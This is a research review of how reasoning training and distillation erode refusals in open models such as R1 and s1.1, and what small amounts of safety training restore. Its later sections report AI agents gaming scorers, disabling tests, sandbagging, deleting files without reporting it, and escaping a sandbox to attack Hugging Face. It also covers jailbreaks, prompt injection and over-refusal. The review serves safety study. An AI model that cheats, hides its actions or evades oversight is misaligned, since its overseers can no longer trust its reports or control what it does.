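A model can label a request as unsafe and still help, because recognising harm and refusing are partly separate inside it. Zhao and colleagues found this in chat models without a chain of thought, and Yong and Bach later repeated part of that work on reasoning models.

The directions for compliance and perceived harmfulness were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of around 0.1. Unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions, so this is roughly the result to expect if the two traits had little to do with each other.

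A version of Zhao and colleagues' classification test gives stronger evidence that separate mechanisms control compliance and perceived harmfulness. When the researchers made the model less compliant, it refused even to classify a harmful request, but when they lowered perceived harmfulness instead, it classified the request as safe. If one mechanism controlled both, the two changes should not have produced such different failures.

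This separation helps to explain how mathematics training can weaken a model's refusals so much while leaving its ability to recognise harmful requests almost intact. The training can make the model more willing to comply with requests it still recognises as harmful.

The mechanisms still interact, because an excuse in the chain of thought both raises compliance and lowers perceived harmfulness. A model might therefore classify a request correctly when asked about it directly, then represent it as less harmful halfway through its own reasoning. A test that only asks models to identify harmful requests would not detect this. All the reasoning models that Yong and Bach tested this way would have passed, including those in s1.1-7B's family, which helped with most of the same requests.

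### How R1, its distilled versions and gpt-oss learned to reason

The training histories of the main open reasoning models differ in when, and whether, they included safety.

| Model | Starting point | Reasoning training | Documented safety training during or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Raw DeepSeek-V3 | Reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, then more reinforcement learning | A safety reward in the last 400 steps |
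| Five smaller distilled R1 models | Raw Qwen and Llama models | Fine-tuning on the same 800,000 samples | None |
| R1-70b | Llama 3.3 70B chat model | Fine-tuning on the same 800,000 samples | None |
| s1.1-7B | Qwen2.5 7B chat model | Fine-tuning on 1,000 problems | None |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI's own raw model | Reinforcement learning similar to that used for o3 | Training to reason about safety policies |

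DeepSeek trained both R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 from the same base model. R1 therefore didn't start with V3's refusals, although DeepSeek reused some of V3's fine-tuning data to train it. The differences between the two models come from their different training and aren't direct evidence that reasoning training removed refusals.

DeepSeek trained a reward model on the 106,000 labelled prompts to score R1's chain of thought as well as its answer. It kept the safety stage short because longer training with rewards of this general kind risked teaching R1 to exploit flaws in the reward model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) finds some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3, and attributes R1's weaknesses to its lack of extensive safety training.

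In DeepSeek's own tests on 1,120 sensitive questions, R1 and V3 gave unsafe answers about equally often when the subject was discrimination (19.7% and 20.3%), but R1 gave them more often on illegal activity (28.9% against 17.3%) and harmful behaviour (32.5% against 17.5%). This may be because R1 was trained so heavily on problem-solving, and a request for help with a crime often looks like a problem to solve, while an invitation to express a prejudice usually doesn't. DeepSeek didn't test that explanation.

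The distilled models missed R1's safety stage. DeepSeek generated the reasoning samples in the 800,000-sample dataset used to train them with an intermediate version of R1, before that stage began. About 78% of the samples cover mathematics, code, science or logic, and DeepSeek kept only correct responses to these problems. Any refusals the distilled models learned from the dataset probably came from the remaining samples, some of which DeepSeek had reused from V3.

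In its guidelines for the chains of thought in those remaining samples, DeepSeek asked for reasoning that begins by considering who the user is and what they need, including unstated needs. That is sensible for most requests, but in a model with weak refusals it might also encourage guesses about why somebody innocent would want to steal credit card details. It can't be the whole explanation, since s1.1 made such guesses without having seen the typical phrases.

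Yamaguchi and colleagues found some evidence of this shared teaching in two distilled R1 models. For a request about identity theft, they compared five similar opening sentences for the chain of thought and generated 15 continuations from each. Both models nearly always refused when the opening described someone asking about identity theft, but usually helped when it framed the request as the model's own problem to work out. However, one opening of the second kind led mostly to refusals in one of the models.

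The chains of thought that Yong and Bach print fit this pattern too. Those from s1.1 often begin by taking on the task, as a student would begin a mathematics problem, while the example from the version with 50 safety examples begins by noting what the user is asking for. A few examples can't establish a cause, but they suggest that training on mathematics could weaken refusals by teaching the model to treat every prompt as a problem to solve.

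For gpt-oss, OpenAI instead used deliberative alignment to teach the models to refuse a wide range of requests and resist jailbreaks, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In this method, the model first learns from examples in which a model recalls and applies safety policies in its chain of thought. Reinforcement learning then rewards responses that a judge model rates as safe. When gpt-oss-20b receives a harmful request, the model typically checks in its chain of thought whether the policy allows an answer.

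OpenAI also filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biology knowledge, out of gpt-oss's pretraining data. That should reduce the model's knowledge of such material, but wouldn't by itself train it to refuse.

### Does distillation erode refusals?

The six small, distilled R1 models all have weak refusals, but only R1-70b started from a chat model, so it is the only one whose refusals distillation could have weakened. It did worse than that chat model on all four direct tests that Zhou and colleagues ran, which is good evidence that distillation weakened its refusals.

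*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) gives a more mixed picture. It compares distilled R1 models with chat models of the same family and size on a Chinese safety test, where a higher score is safer:

| Distilled R1 model | Distilled model's score | Chat model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 54.4% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| Llama 8B | 76.5% | 69.2% |
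| Qwen 14B | 81.9% | 91.6% |
| Llama 70B | 82.6% | 87.4% |

Three distilled models scored lower than the chat models they were compared with, and two scored higher. The two largest, which were compared with the safest chat models, both scored lower. In one of the test's categories, all five distilled models did worse, by between 2 and 25 percentage points. But the distilled Llama 8B model scored higher overall than a chat model that had been through Meta's safety training, so a distilled model is not necessarily less safe overall.

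Distillation can also produce models that refuse fairly often. Much like the distilled R1 models, Qwen3-8B learned to reason from a larger model, in its case a Qwen3 model, and had no reinforcement learning of its own. In the tests by Yamaguchi and colleagues, it refused more often than the two distilled R1 models. Its teacher had completed its full training, including a general stage of reinforcement learning, whereas the distilled R1 models learned to reason from an unfinished model. The two families also differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the content of the teacher's outputs matters more than distillation itself.

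### When reasoning training includes safety

Reasoning models rank among both the safest and the most vulnerable open models, which suggests that reasoning does not always weaken refusals. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters. The three safest, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and gpt-oss-120b, were all reasoning models. The distilled R1 models were among the three most vulnerable families and consistently did worse than the models that the researchers treated as their parents.

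This ranking measures vulnerability to attack rather than compliance with direct requests. The prompts included 56 kinds of jailbreak, and the researchers added further attacks. For each set of prompts, they used the result from the most successful attack. Seed-OSS-36B, which ended up in one of the most vulnerable families, produced unsafe responses only 0.6% of the time until one type of attack raised the rate to 96.5%. The order might have been quite different on direct requests alone.

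The scoring was also stricter for reasoning models, because a response counted as safe only if both the chain of thought and the answer were safe. This makes the success of gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next more impressive.

Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps because it lets a model reflect and turn back from an unsafe response. That is plausible, especially for gpt-oss, whose refusals form gradually during the chain of thought. But we can't tell from the ranking how much is due to reasoning and how much to the developer's work on safety. They partly attribute the differences between model families to how much companies had invested in safety. They conclude that developers should make safety an explicit goal of later training and distillation, which fits the evidence better than a general claim that reasoning makes models safer.

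*COSMO-RL* (2025) provides stronger evidence by training the same model, R1-70b, further with reinforcement learning that rewarded safety and ability together. The model's rate of harmful responses on HarmBench fell from 21.8% to 0.5%. It lost about one percentage point on each of two tests of science and mathematics, and gained between 7 and 9 points on three others, including a harder mathematics test and a programming test. These results show that R1-70b could have had much stronger refusals without giving up its ability to reason, though they don't show whether the model also began to refuse harmless requests.

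## What does a small amount of safety training add, and where does it fail?

Ten training examples are enough to turn a reasoning model that helps with most harmful requests into one that refuses nearly all of them. A low harmful compliance rate on direct requests is therefore weak evidence of safety, because a developer can achieve it with very little training. Models trained this way also refuse many harmless questions. Even after training on a thousand examples, they often help when the harmful aim is spread across a text instead of stated in one place.

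### Ten examples

Yong and Bach showed that 50 safety examples could stop s1.1-7B from losing its refusals. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to restore the refusals after they were lost. They fine-tuned the finished s1.1-7B separately on three public safety datasets, using ten examples from each. DirectRefusal gives every harmful request the same short chain of thought and a refusal. STAR-1 is the dataset from which Yong and Bach took their 50 examples. In R1-ACT, the chain of thought contains a judgement of whether the request is harmful, followed by a decision about what to do.

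The table compares these models with ones trained on the full datasets. The safety figures are averages over three sets of harmful prompts, one of which consists of jailbreaks. The harmless prompts come from XSTest.

| Safety data | Examples | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3% | 100% |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3% | 51.8% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5% | 49.8% |
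| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2% | 30.2% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4% | 49.2% |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4% | 43.8% |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4% | 81.2% |

On harmful prompts alone, all three ten-example models looked safer than s1.1-7B's parent chat model, which scored 82.8%. But they answered only 30 to 52% of the harmless prompts. The models trained on DirectRefusal and STAR-1 examples relied heavily on stock refusals from their training data. The ten R1-ACT examples were all harmful requests. The full R1-ACT dataset also includes harmless ones, which probably explains why the model trained on it answered far more harmless prompts.

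That model did much worse on a fourth set of harmful prompts, BeaverTails. It gave harmful responses 40.0% of the time, down from 55.1% before any safety training. A different classifier graded this set, so it is unclear how much of the worse result comes from the prompts and how much from the grading.

### Why so few examples are enough

Ten examples can't teach a model which of several hundred unfamiliar requests are dangerous. Xie and colleagues conclude that the model already had this knowledge and that the training only activated it. This fits Yong and Bach's finding that reasoning models label harmful prompts as unsafe but help anyway.

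Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, looked for dormant refusals inside chat models. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the rate of unsafe responses from near zero to as much as 85.7%. In one of these models, they converted each layer's activity into scores for possible next words, then compared the scores of words that typically begin a refusal with those of words that begin a compliant answer. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew through the later layers, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended up stronger. Ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe responses back to zero.

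*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single safety example fully restored safety in five chat models, however many harmful examples the earlier fine-tuning had included. That is far fewer than the 500 to 1,000 examples that *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) found sufficient, but that study added refusals while first teaching models to follow instructions, which may be harder than restoring refusals a model once had.

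The evidence for activation is therefore strongest for models like s1.1-7B, whose parent refused reliably. Most distilled R1 models are a harder case because they started from base models, and none of these experiments tested training them on ten examples.

Activation also can't be the whole explanation. If the training had only activated the model's knowledge of harm, the model should still answer harmless questions. A model that answers fewer than half of the harmless XSTest prompts seems to have learned a cruder rule, such as refusing whatever sounds dangerous.

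### Refusals before any safety training

Even base models, which have had no safety training, refuse some harmful requests. *base llms refuse too*, a 2024 LessWrong post, reports that three base models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. One of the three, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on text that predates ChatGPT, so it can't have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's answers. It still refused about half of the requests, often by claiming that it didn't understand or couldn't help. The researchers' best guess is that people say such things very often on the internet.

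Commenters objected that the two newer models, from Google and Alibaba, may not have been so raw. Google had filtered unsafe text out of its model's training data. Alibaba had mixed instructions and model-written text into the training data for a later version of its model, and may have done the same for the tested one.

The rates also vary widely between models. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, Peng, Rong and colleagues (2026) report that before instruction tuning, a Qwen model refused 97.5% of direct harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B refused 47.5%, and Ministral 3 8B refused 29.5%. After tuning, the Llama model refused 96.0% and the Ministral model 85.5%. On a test of direct requests, the untuned Qwen model could easily pass for one with thorough safety training.

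Raw models' refusals can be very fragile. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), a raw model gave harmful responses to either 0.2% or 42.4% of unsafe requests, depending on trivial differences in formatting at the start of its reply.

Other refusals just reflect incompetence. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes a model that refused all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, a West African language, but wrote Hausa too poorly to be much help with anything. A judge model rated 96.2% of the refusals as low quality, and the tested model was unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts.

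### When the harmful aim has to be inferred

A model that reads long documents has to infer some of the user's aims. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models still refuse when the aim they infer is harmful.

The test presents each of 100 harmful requests in four ways. In the control, called direct retrieval, the full request appears somewhere in the text. The other three versions contain only pieces of the request, and no single piece states the whole aim. The simplest has two pieces that the model only needs to combine. The next has three, which the model must connect in order. The last has four, and the model must also infer a missing link between them. The final question is always the same and sounds neutral. Each version is run with no other text, then with the pieces scattered through 16,000 and 64,000 tokens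 from books, for a total of 1,200 test cases.

A judge model scored each response from 1 to 5, and a response counted as unsafe only if it scored 5, which meant it fully achieved the harmful aim. Partial help counted as safe, so these figures probably understate how often the models gave some harmful help.

When the text contained the full request, the 15 models in the main comparison averaged 100% safe responses with no added text and 95% in the longest texts. When they had to infer the aim, the averages fell to 55% and 42%. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b fell from 91% with no added text to 40% in the longest texts, and DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 36% to 26%.

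The models could usually work out the aim. gpt-oss-20b pieced together the right aim in 95 to 100% of cases on harmless versions of the task, but it responded safely only 40% of the time on the hardest harmful version in the longest texts.

Users of gpt-oss can set how much it reasons, and more reasoning made its responses considerably safer. In the longest texts, the share of safe responses from gpt-oss-120b rose from 12% at low effort to 40% at medium and 63% at high. The chains of thought of gpt-oss-20b suggest that more reasoning helps the model recognise harm. In texts of 16,000 tokens, it put the pieces together without recognising the result as harmful in 72.7% of cases at low effort and 13.0% at high effort. The share of cases in which it warned about the harm but complied anyway also fell, from 20.3% to 10.0%.

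Unlike in self-jailbreaking, the model often doesn't notice the harm at all, especially at low reasoning effort. Direct requests can't reveal this weakness because they state the harm explicitly.

Fu and colleagues also tested two safety-tuned versions of R1-7B, a distilled R1 model built on Qwen. One was trained on STAR-1, and the other with SafePath, which teaches the model to begin its chain of thought with a short reminder about safety.

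| Version of R1-7B | Safe when the request is written out | Safe when the aim must be inferred | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| With SafePath | 100% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| With STAR-1 | 100% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

Both tuned versions had perfect scores on direct retrieval. When they had to infer a request's harmful aim, 18% of the SafePath model's responses and 45% of the STAR-1 model's were unsafe. A test that used only plain requests would miss this difference.

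The training helped, since the original model's responses were unsafe 66% of the time. But both tuned models refused over a third of the harmless XSTest prompts, so part of the improvement may come from refusing more prompts of every kind. Running the harmless version of the task on the tuned models would help settle this.

### Training that aims deeper

Three newer methods try to make safety part of how a model reasons, instead of only teaching it to refuse.

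In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) have the model write its own safety training examples. They tell it that a prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, then collect its chain of thought and answer. A safety classifier discards bad examples, and the model trains on the rest with that instruction removed. The training data also includes the model's normal answers to harmless prompts.

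Training examples in a model's own style should disturb its reasoning less, and Xie and colleagues found evidence for this. Training s1.1-7B on the three full safety datasets, written largely by other models, cut its average score on reasoning tests from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7%. When s1.1-7B rewrote the examples in its own words before training on them, its average was between 42.3% and 48.7%.

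In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, Kim and colleagues (2026) blame harmful compliance on the order of steps in the chain of thought, which goes straight from understanding a problem to solving it. They trained models on 1,000 examples with an extra step in between, where the model states whether the request is harmful and stops if it is. R1-7B's harmful compliance rate was 14.3% with that step in the training data and 31.5% without it.

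*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds safety training earlier, after a raw model has learned from general text but before it learns to be an assistant. The raw model writes a document for both harmful and ordinary prompts, covering the user's aim, the relevant knowledge and the likely consequences. It then writes a chain of thought and an answer, and trains on about 200 million tokens of this material.

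The table shows each method's results before and after training. Each team used its own mix of direct requests and jailbreaks, so the harmful response rates are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Model | Harmful responses | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Average on reasoning or general ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe | R1-7B | 57.9% → 39.2% | 1.2% → 0.4% | 69.2% → 69.6% |
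| ThinkSafe | Qwen3-8B | 26.0% → 5.6% | 0.4% → 1.2% | 76.1% → 78.4% |
| Changed reasoning structure, 1,000 examples | R1-7B | 82.2% → 14.3% | 0% → 31.6% | 72.6% → 69.5% |
| Changed reasoning structure, 3,000 examples | R1-7B | 82.2% → 10.4% | 0% → 2.4% | 72.6% → 70.5% |
| Safety mid-training | Qwen3-8B, raw | 25.4% → 4.9% | – | 70.3% → 77.1% |

ThinkSafe did not reduce these two models' reasoning performance, and they still answered nearly all the harmless prompts. But R1-7B still gave harmful responses to more than a third of the harmful prompts. Lee and colleagues assume that a model still has safety knowledge from earlier training, which may be less true of the distilled R1 models. Safety also improved on several public test sets, including one of jailbreaks, but the researchers tested only single prompts, not conversations or agents. The same classifier chose the training examples and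 graded the responses for harm, so the models may have learned to satisfy that classifier in particular.

With the changed reasoning structure, models also became safer against several kinds of jailbreak and in conversations that gradually become harmful. In those conversations, the harmful response rate fell from 52.5% to 15%, averaged over several models. On one difficult set of jailbreaks, however, R1-7B still complied 36.8% of the time.

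The results of this method depend heavily on the share of harmless examples in the training data. With no harmless examples among the 1,000, R1-7B refused 84.4% of harmless prompts. With 500 harmless examples, it refused only 2% of them, but its harmful compliance rate was 73.4%, not far below its rate before the training. The version trained on 3,000 examples did well on both measures.

R1-7B lost only two or three points on reasoning tests, but Xie and colleagues found a much larger drop with R1-ACT, an earlier dataset from the same group that uses nearly the same three steps. Training on R1-ACT cut s1.1-7B's reasoning average from 57.8% to 21.1%.

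Results for STAR-1 conflict in a similar way. After training R1-7B on it, In and colleagues measured 9.0% harmful compliance on StrongREJECT and 30.0% over-refusal, while Lee and colleagues measured 47.9% and 2.4%. Their graders differed far too little to explain this, since their StrongREJECT figures for the original R1-7B were only ten points apart. Differences in training settings are a likelier explanation. Knowing which safety dataset a developer used is therefore not enough to predict how the model will behave.

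Safety mid-training has the best evidence of surviving later training. After fine-tuning on general data with no safety examples, the mid-trained Qwen3-4B gave harmful responses 7.6% of the time, compared with 13.6% for a model without mid-training. Removing safety data and rewards from later reinforcement learning lowered the mid-trained model's safety score by 1.4 points and the other model's by 13.2.

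The timing of the training seems to matter as well as the data. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same chains of thought left the harmful response rate at 22.8%, compared with 7.5% after mid-training.

The rise in general ability is partly an artefact, because a raw model hasn't yet learned to answer questions properly. But after both versions had gone through similar fine-tuning, the mid-trained Qwen3-8B was still ahead, 78.1% to 73.6%. These averages exclude test sets that shared sources with the training data, so the gains carry over to new prompts. The researchers tested the method only on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

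None of the three teams kept a whole category of harm out of the training data in their main experiments, so their results are better evidence that the training carries over to new wording and new attacks than to unfamiliar kinds of harm. They also didn't use a task like Fu and colleagues', so it is unclear whether these deeper methods would do better than SafePath and STAR-1 when a model has to infer the harmful aim.

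## Is a model that does not refuse also misaligned in other ways?

A model that does not refuse is not necessarily misaligned in other ways. Willingness to help with harmful requests seems largely separate from deception, cheating and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). But some kinds of training make several of these traits worse at once, so a developer whose model has stopped refusing has good reason to check for the others.

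These failures can hurt people who never ask for anything harmful. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to fix a failing test, and the agent might disable the test and report success. A count of refusals can't detect this, because the agent shouldn't refuse the request.

### Insecure code and harmful requests

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained chat models on examples of the assistant writing code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then behaved in toxic and problematic ways on general prompts, and that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had produced many others.

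The effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, so the flawed code alone can't be responsible. The effect probably depends on the assistant slipping flaws into the work of people who hadn't asked for them.

Betley's team also trained models to accept harmful requests. These models complied with harmful requests far more often than the insecure-code models did, but were much less likely to express hostile aims when asked ordinary questions. The insecure-code models still usually refused harmful requests, so they would have scored better on a refusal test despite expressing hostile aims more often.

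A plausible reason is that one kind of training teaches the model to oblige the user, even a criminal, while the other teaches it to harm the user by sabotaging their program. The comparison is good evidence that a model can lose its refusals without acquiring hostile aims. It doesn't show that this always happens, because the experiments covered only a few chat models and one way of teaching them to comply.

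*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a different account, in which narrow fine-tuning erodes the alignment a model already had. If this erosion extends beyond refusals, a model that accidentally stopped refusing after mathematics training may have lost other aligned behaviors too.

Later work found that reward hacking can generalise in a similar way. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on fairly harmless examples of reward hacking later hacked rewards in ways that required serious harm and evading oversight. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in August 2026 about models that learned to cheat during training.

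Reasoning models are especially prone to learning to cheat, because their reinforcement learning usually relies on automated scoring, which is often imperfect. A developer who trains heavily on automatically scored problems and neglects safety could produce a model that complies with harmful requests and cheats, without either trait causing the other.

### Models that are permissive by design

Hermes 4 is a useful case because Nous Research wanted it to refuse less. The company's RefusalBench uses Claude Sonnet 4 to identify refusals and averages the results of five runs. A higher score generally means fewer refusals.

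*Hermes 4 Technical Report* gives scores for seven models that can answer with or without a chain of thought:

| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 14B | 74.3 | 39.9 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 59.5 | 49.0 |
| Hermes 4 405B | 57.1 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 42.2 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 34.3 | 15.3 |
| Cogito 405B | 15.4 | 12.1 |
| Cogito 70B | 15.3 | 13.3 |

All seven models refused less when they reasoned, although their weights were the same in both modes. But a May 2025 update of R1 scored 16.7, lower than the non-reasoning DeepSeek V3 at 28.1, so reasoning models don't always refuse less than related models that don't reason.

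Among closed models on RefusalBench, xAI's Grok 4 scored 51.3, GPT-4o 17.7, Claude Sonnet 4 17.0 and GPT-5 11.3. The updated R1 refused about as often as Claude Sonnet 4, even though the original R1 helped with more than nine in ten cyberattack requests. The two results aren't directly comparable, because RefusalBench covers much more than requests for dangerous help.

Nous Research defends permissiveness on the grounds that users should decide how a model behaves. Its report criticises "policy rigidity", the tendency to put policy compliance first even when a prompt is clearly fictional. For example, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 often interrupted role-play with disclaimers about being an AI, whereas Hermes 4 usually stayed in character.

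The developers also instructed several models not to be sycophantic. Most sounded less polite but reasoned as before. Hermes 4's chain of thought included an explicit aim to steer the conversation away from deference. This suggests that a permissive model needn't be sycophantic, though the evidence is a few examples that its developers chose.

The report also found that Hermes 4's persona changed markedly with its system prompt, and even with the formatting of its turn in the conversation. A user can therefore make it a blunt critic, but may be able to make it a manipulative companion just as easily. The tests that the report lists under alignment cover following instructions, answering difficult prompts, judging other answers and avoiding refusals. None of them measures deception or cheating, so they don't show whether Hermes 4 is otherwise well behaved.

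AI companies also make permissive models for internal use, called helpful-only models, which are trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Evaluators use them to find out what a model could do for an attacker, because refusals would hide some of its ability. These tests work only if the helpful-only model performs as well as it can. If it secretly underperformed, the company's product would look safer than it is.

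Evaluators sometimes remove only the safeguards outside the model itself. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that US and UK government agencies disabled the system-level safeguards of closed American models when comparing them with Kimi K3.

A model that obeys everyone is unsafe even if it has no bad aims of its own. A model of this kind that is honest, never cheats and always does its best will still give the best poison recipe it can to anyone who asks. A company can manage this risk with a helpful-only model by controlling which employees have access. Nobody controls access to published weights, so anyone who downloads them can use the model to cause harm.

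A model's obedience can also harm its user. An agent that reads web pages and emails will sometimes come across instructions planted by an attacker, which is called indirect prompt injection. If the agent follows whatever instructions it reads, it may send the user's files to the attacker even if it has no harmful goals.

Nous Research could reply that whoever deploys a model can add filters suited to the job, and that excessive refusals are a real problem. That is a reasonable answer for a business running Hermes 4 as a customer service agent, but not when the person deploying the model intends harm.

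### Six traits compared in reasoning models

If reasoning training eroded alignment in general, a model's aligned behaviors should decline together. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* by comparing open reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with related chat models. They grouped the reasoning models by training method: reinforcement learning, distillation from a stronger model, or fine-tuning on worked examples of reasoning.

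The evaluation covered six traits: resistance to harmful requests, toxic language, stereotyping, moral judgement, protection of personal details, and handling of questions about recent events. It was based only on the final answers. In the privacy test, the prompt contained personal details and examples of an assistant declining to reveal them. The table gives averages for each group.

| Measure | Chat models | Fine-tuned on reasoning | Reinforcement learning | Distilled |
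|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score under neutral instructions | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped replies under neutral instructions | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Moral questions answered correctly | 59.1% | 25.7% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Moral questions refused | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |
| Personal details leaked | 22.4% | 82.7% | – | 5.1% |
| Refusals on events after training | 24.5% | 77.4% | 16.7% | 8.2% |

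The distilled models' weakness on harmful requests was a poor guide to their other behaviour. On a set of adversarial harmful prompts, chat models had a safety score of about 80%, compared with 20% for distilled models. Yet the distilled models were hardly more toxic than the chat models and leaked personal details much less often.

The fine-tuned models refused more than four-fifths of the moral questions, which asked only whether an action was wrong, but their output was the most toxic of any group and leaked the most personal details. An evaluator who counted refusals on that test might have thought them the most cautious.

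Some of those refusals may reflect incompetence. The fine-tuned models also refused 73.6% of questions about events before their training ended, and answered almost none correctly. Small models that have learned to write long chains of thought may fail to produce a usable answer.

Kini and colleagues conclude that reasoning training made all six traits worse, but their summary chart combines results from different groups of models. The safety result comes from the distilled models, the stereotyping result from the models trained with reinforcement learning, and the other four from the fine-tuned models. No single group got worse on all six traits, and the distilled models improved on privacy, where the chart shows a steep drop.

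They suggest that the damage comes from a broad shift in how a model responds, which they measure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = E[log(*P*(*y* | *x*) / *Q*(*y* | *x*))]

Here *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the reasoning model gives response *y* to prompt *x*, *Q*(*y* | *x*) is the chat model's probability for the same response, and E is the average over responses from the reasoning model. The result is zero if the two models behave identically, and grows as the reasoning model favours responses that the chat model would rarely give.

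On the moral questions, the divergence was 410 for a fine-tuned model, 27 for a distilled one and 19 for one trained by reinforcement learning, which fits the fine-tuned group's much worse results. On the toxicity prompts, however, the distilled model diverged slightly more than the reinforcement learning model (357 versus 346), although average toxicity rose by less than 3 points in the distilled group and almost 14 in the reinforcement learning group. The comparison is rough because the divergences come from single models with 1.5 billion parameters and the toxicity scores from whole groups. Still, it seems that a large shift in responses isn't enough to tell which traits have worsened, or whether any have.

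The distilled model measured here was one of the small R1 models, which never had the chat model's safety training, so reasoning training can't explain all of its divergence.

### Cheating by models that refuse well

Models that refuse reliably can still cheat. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The next month, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described another UK evaluation, in which agents from Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions online.

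In a more serious case that July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly offline environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Nobody had asked them to attack the site, so training them to refuse such requests would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

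Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes earlier simulations in which leading models took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. The company has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests, but a broader search of simulated workplaces found new kinds of concerning behaviour.

The best comparison of open and closed models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward hacking test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared storage area deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

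The test covers 20 models, including four with open weights. Faisal gives these results:

| Models | Weights | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | Closed | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Open | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
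| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |

The open models did much worse than the best closed ones, but the two worst results came from closed models. The best open model cheated less often than the worst Gemini 4 model. Small differences mean little with only 25 scenarios; the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

The open models near the bottom for honesty came from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). But Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro refused almost every direct request for help with weapons or cyberattacks in FAR.AI's tests. Refusing blatant requests evidently doesn't guarantee that a developer's models will do ordinary work honestly.

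Three recent closed models, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon, rank in that order on both reward hacking and resistance to misuse. Three models, two of them from one company, are too few to establish a general pattern. Even if the pattern held across more models, the most likely cause would be that some companies work harder on every kind of safety.

The models rank differently on resistance to prompt injection than on cheating. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more than OpenAI's but were among the strongest on the prompt injection test.

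### How far capability explains the cheating

More capable models may cheat less simply because they can do more of the work honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tool-use tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the code that evaluates the result. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions.

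*Reward Hacking Benchmark* takes this to mean that training suppresses cheating only when the model can solve the task honestly. If so, a strong model will look more honest than a weak one on any fixed set of tasks, even if both would cheat equally often on tasks at the limit of their abilities. This could explain some of the gap between open and closed models in Gray Swan's results.

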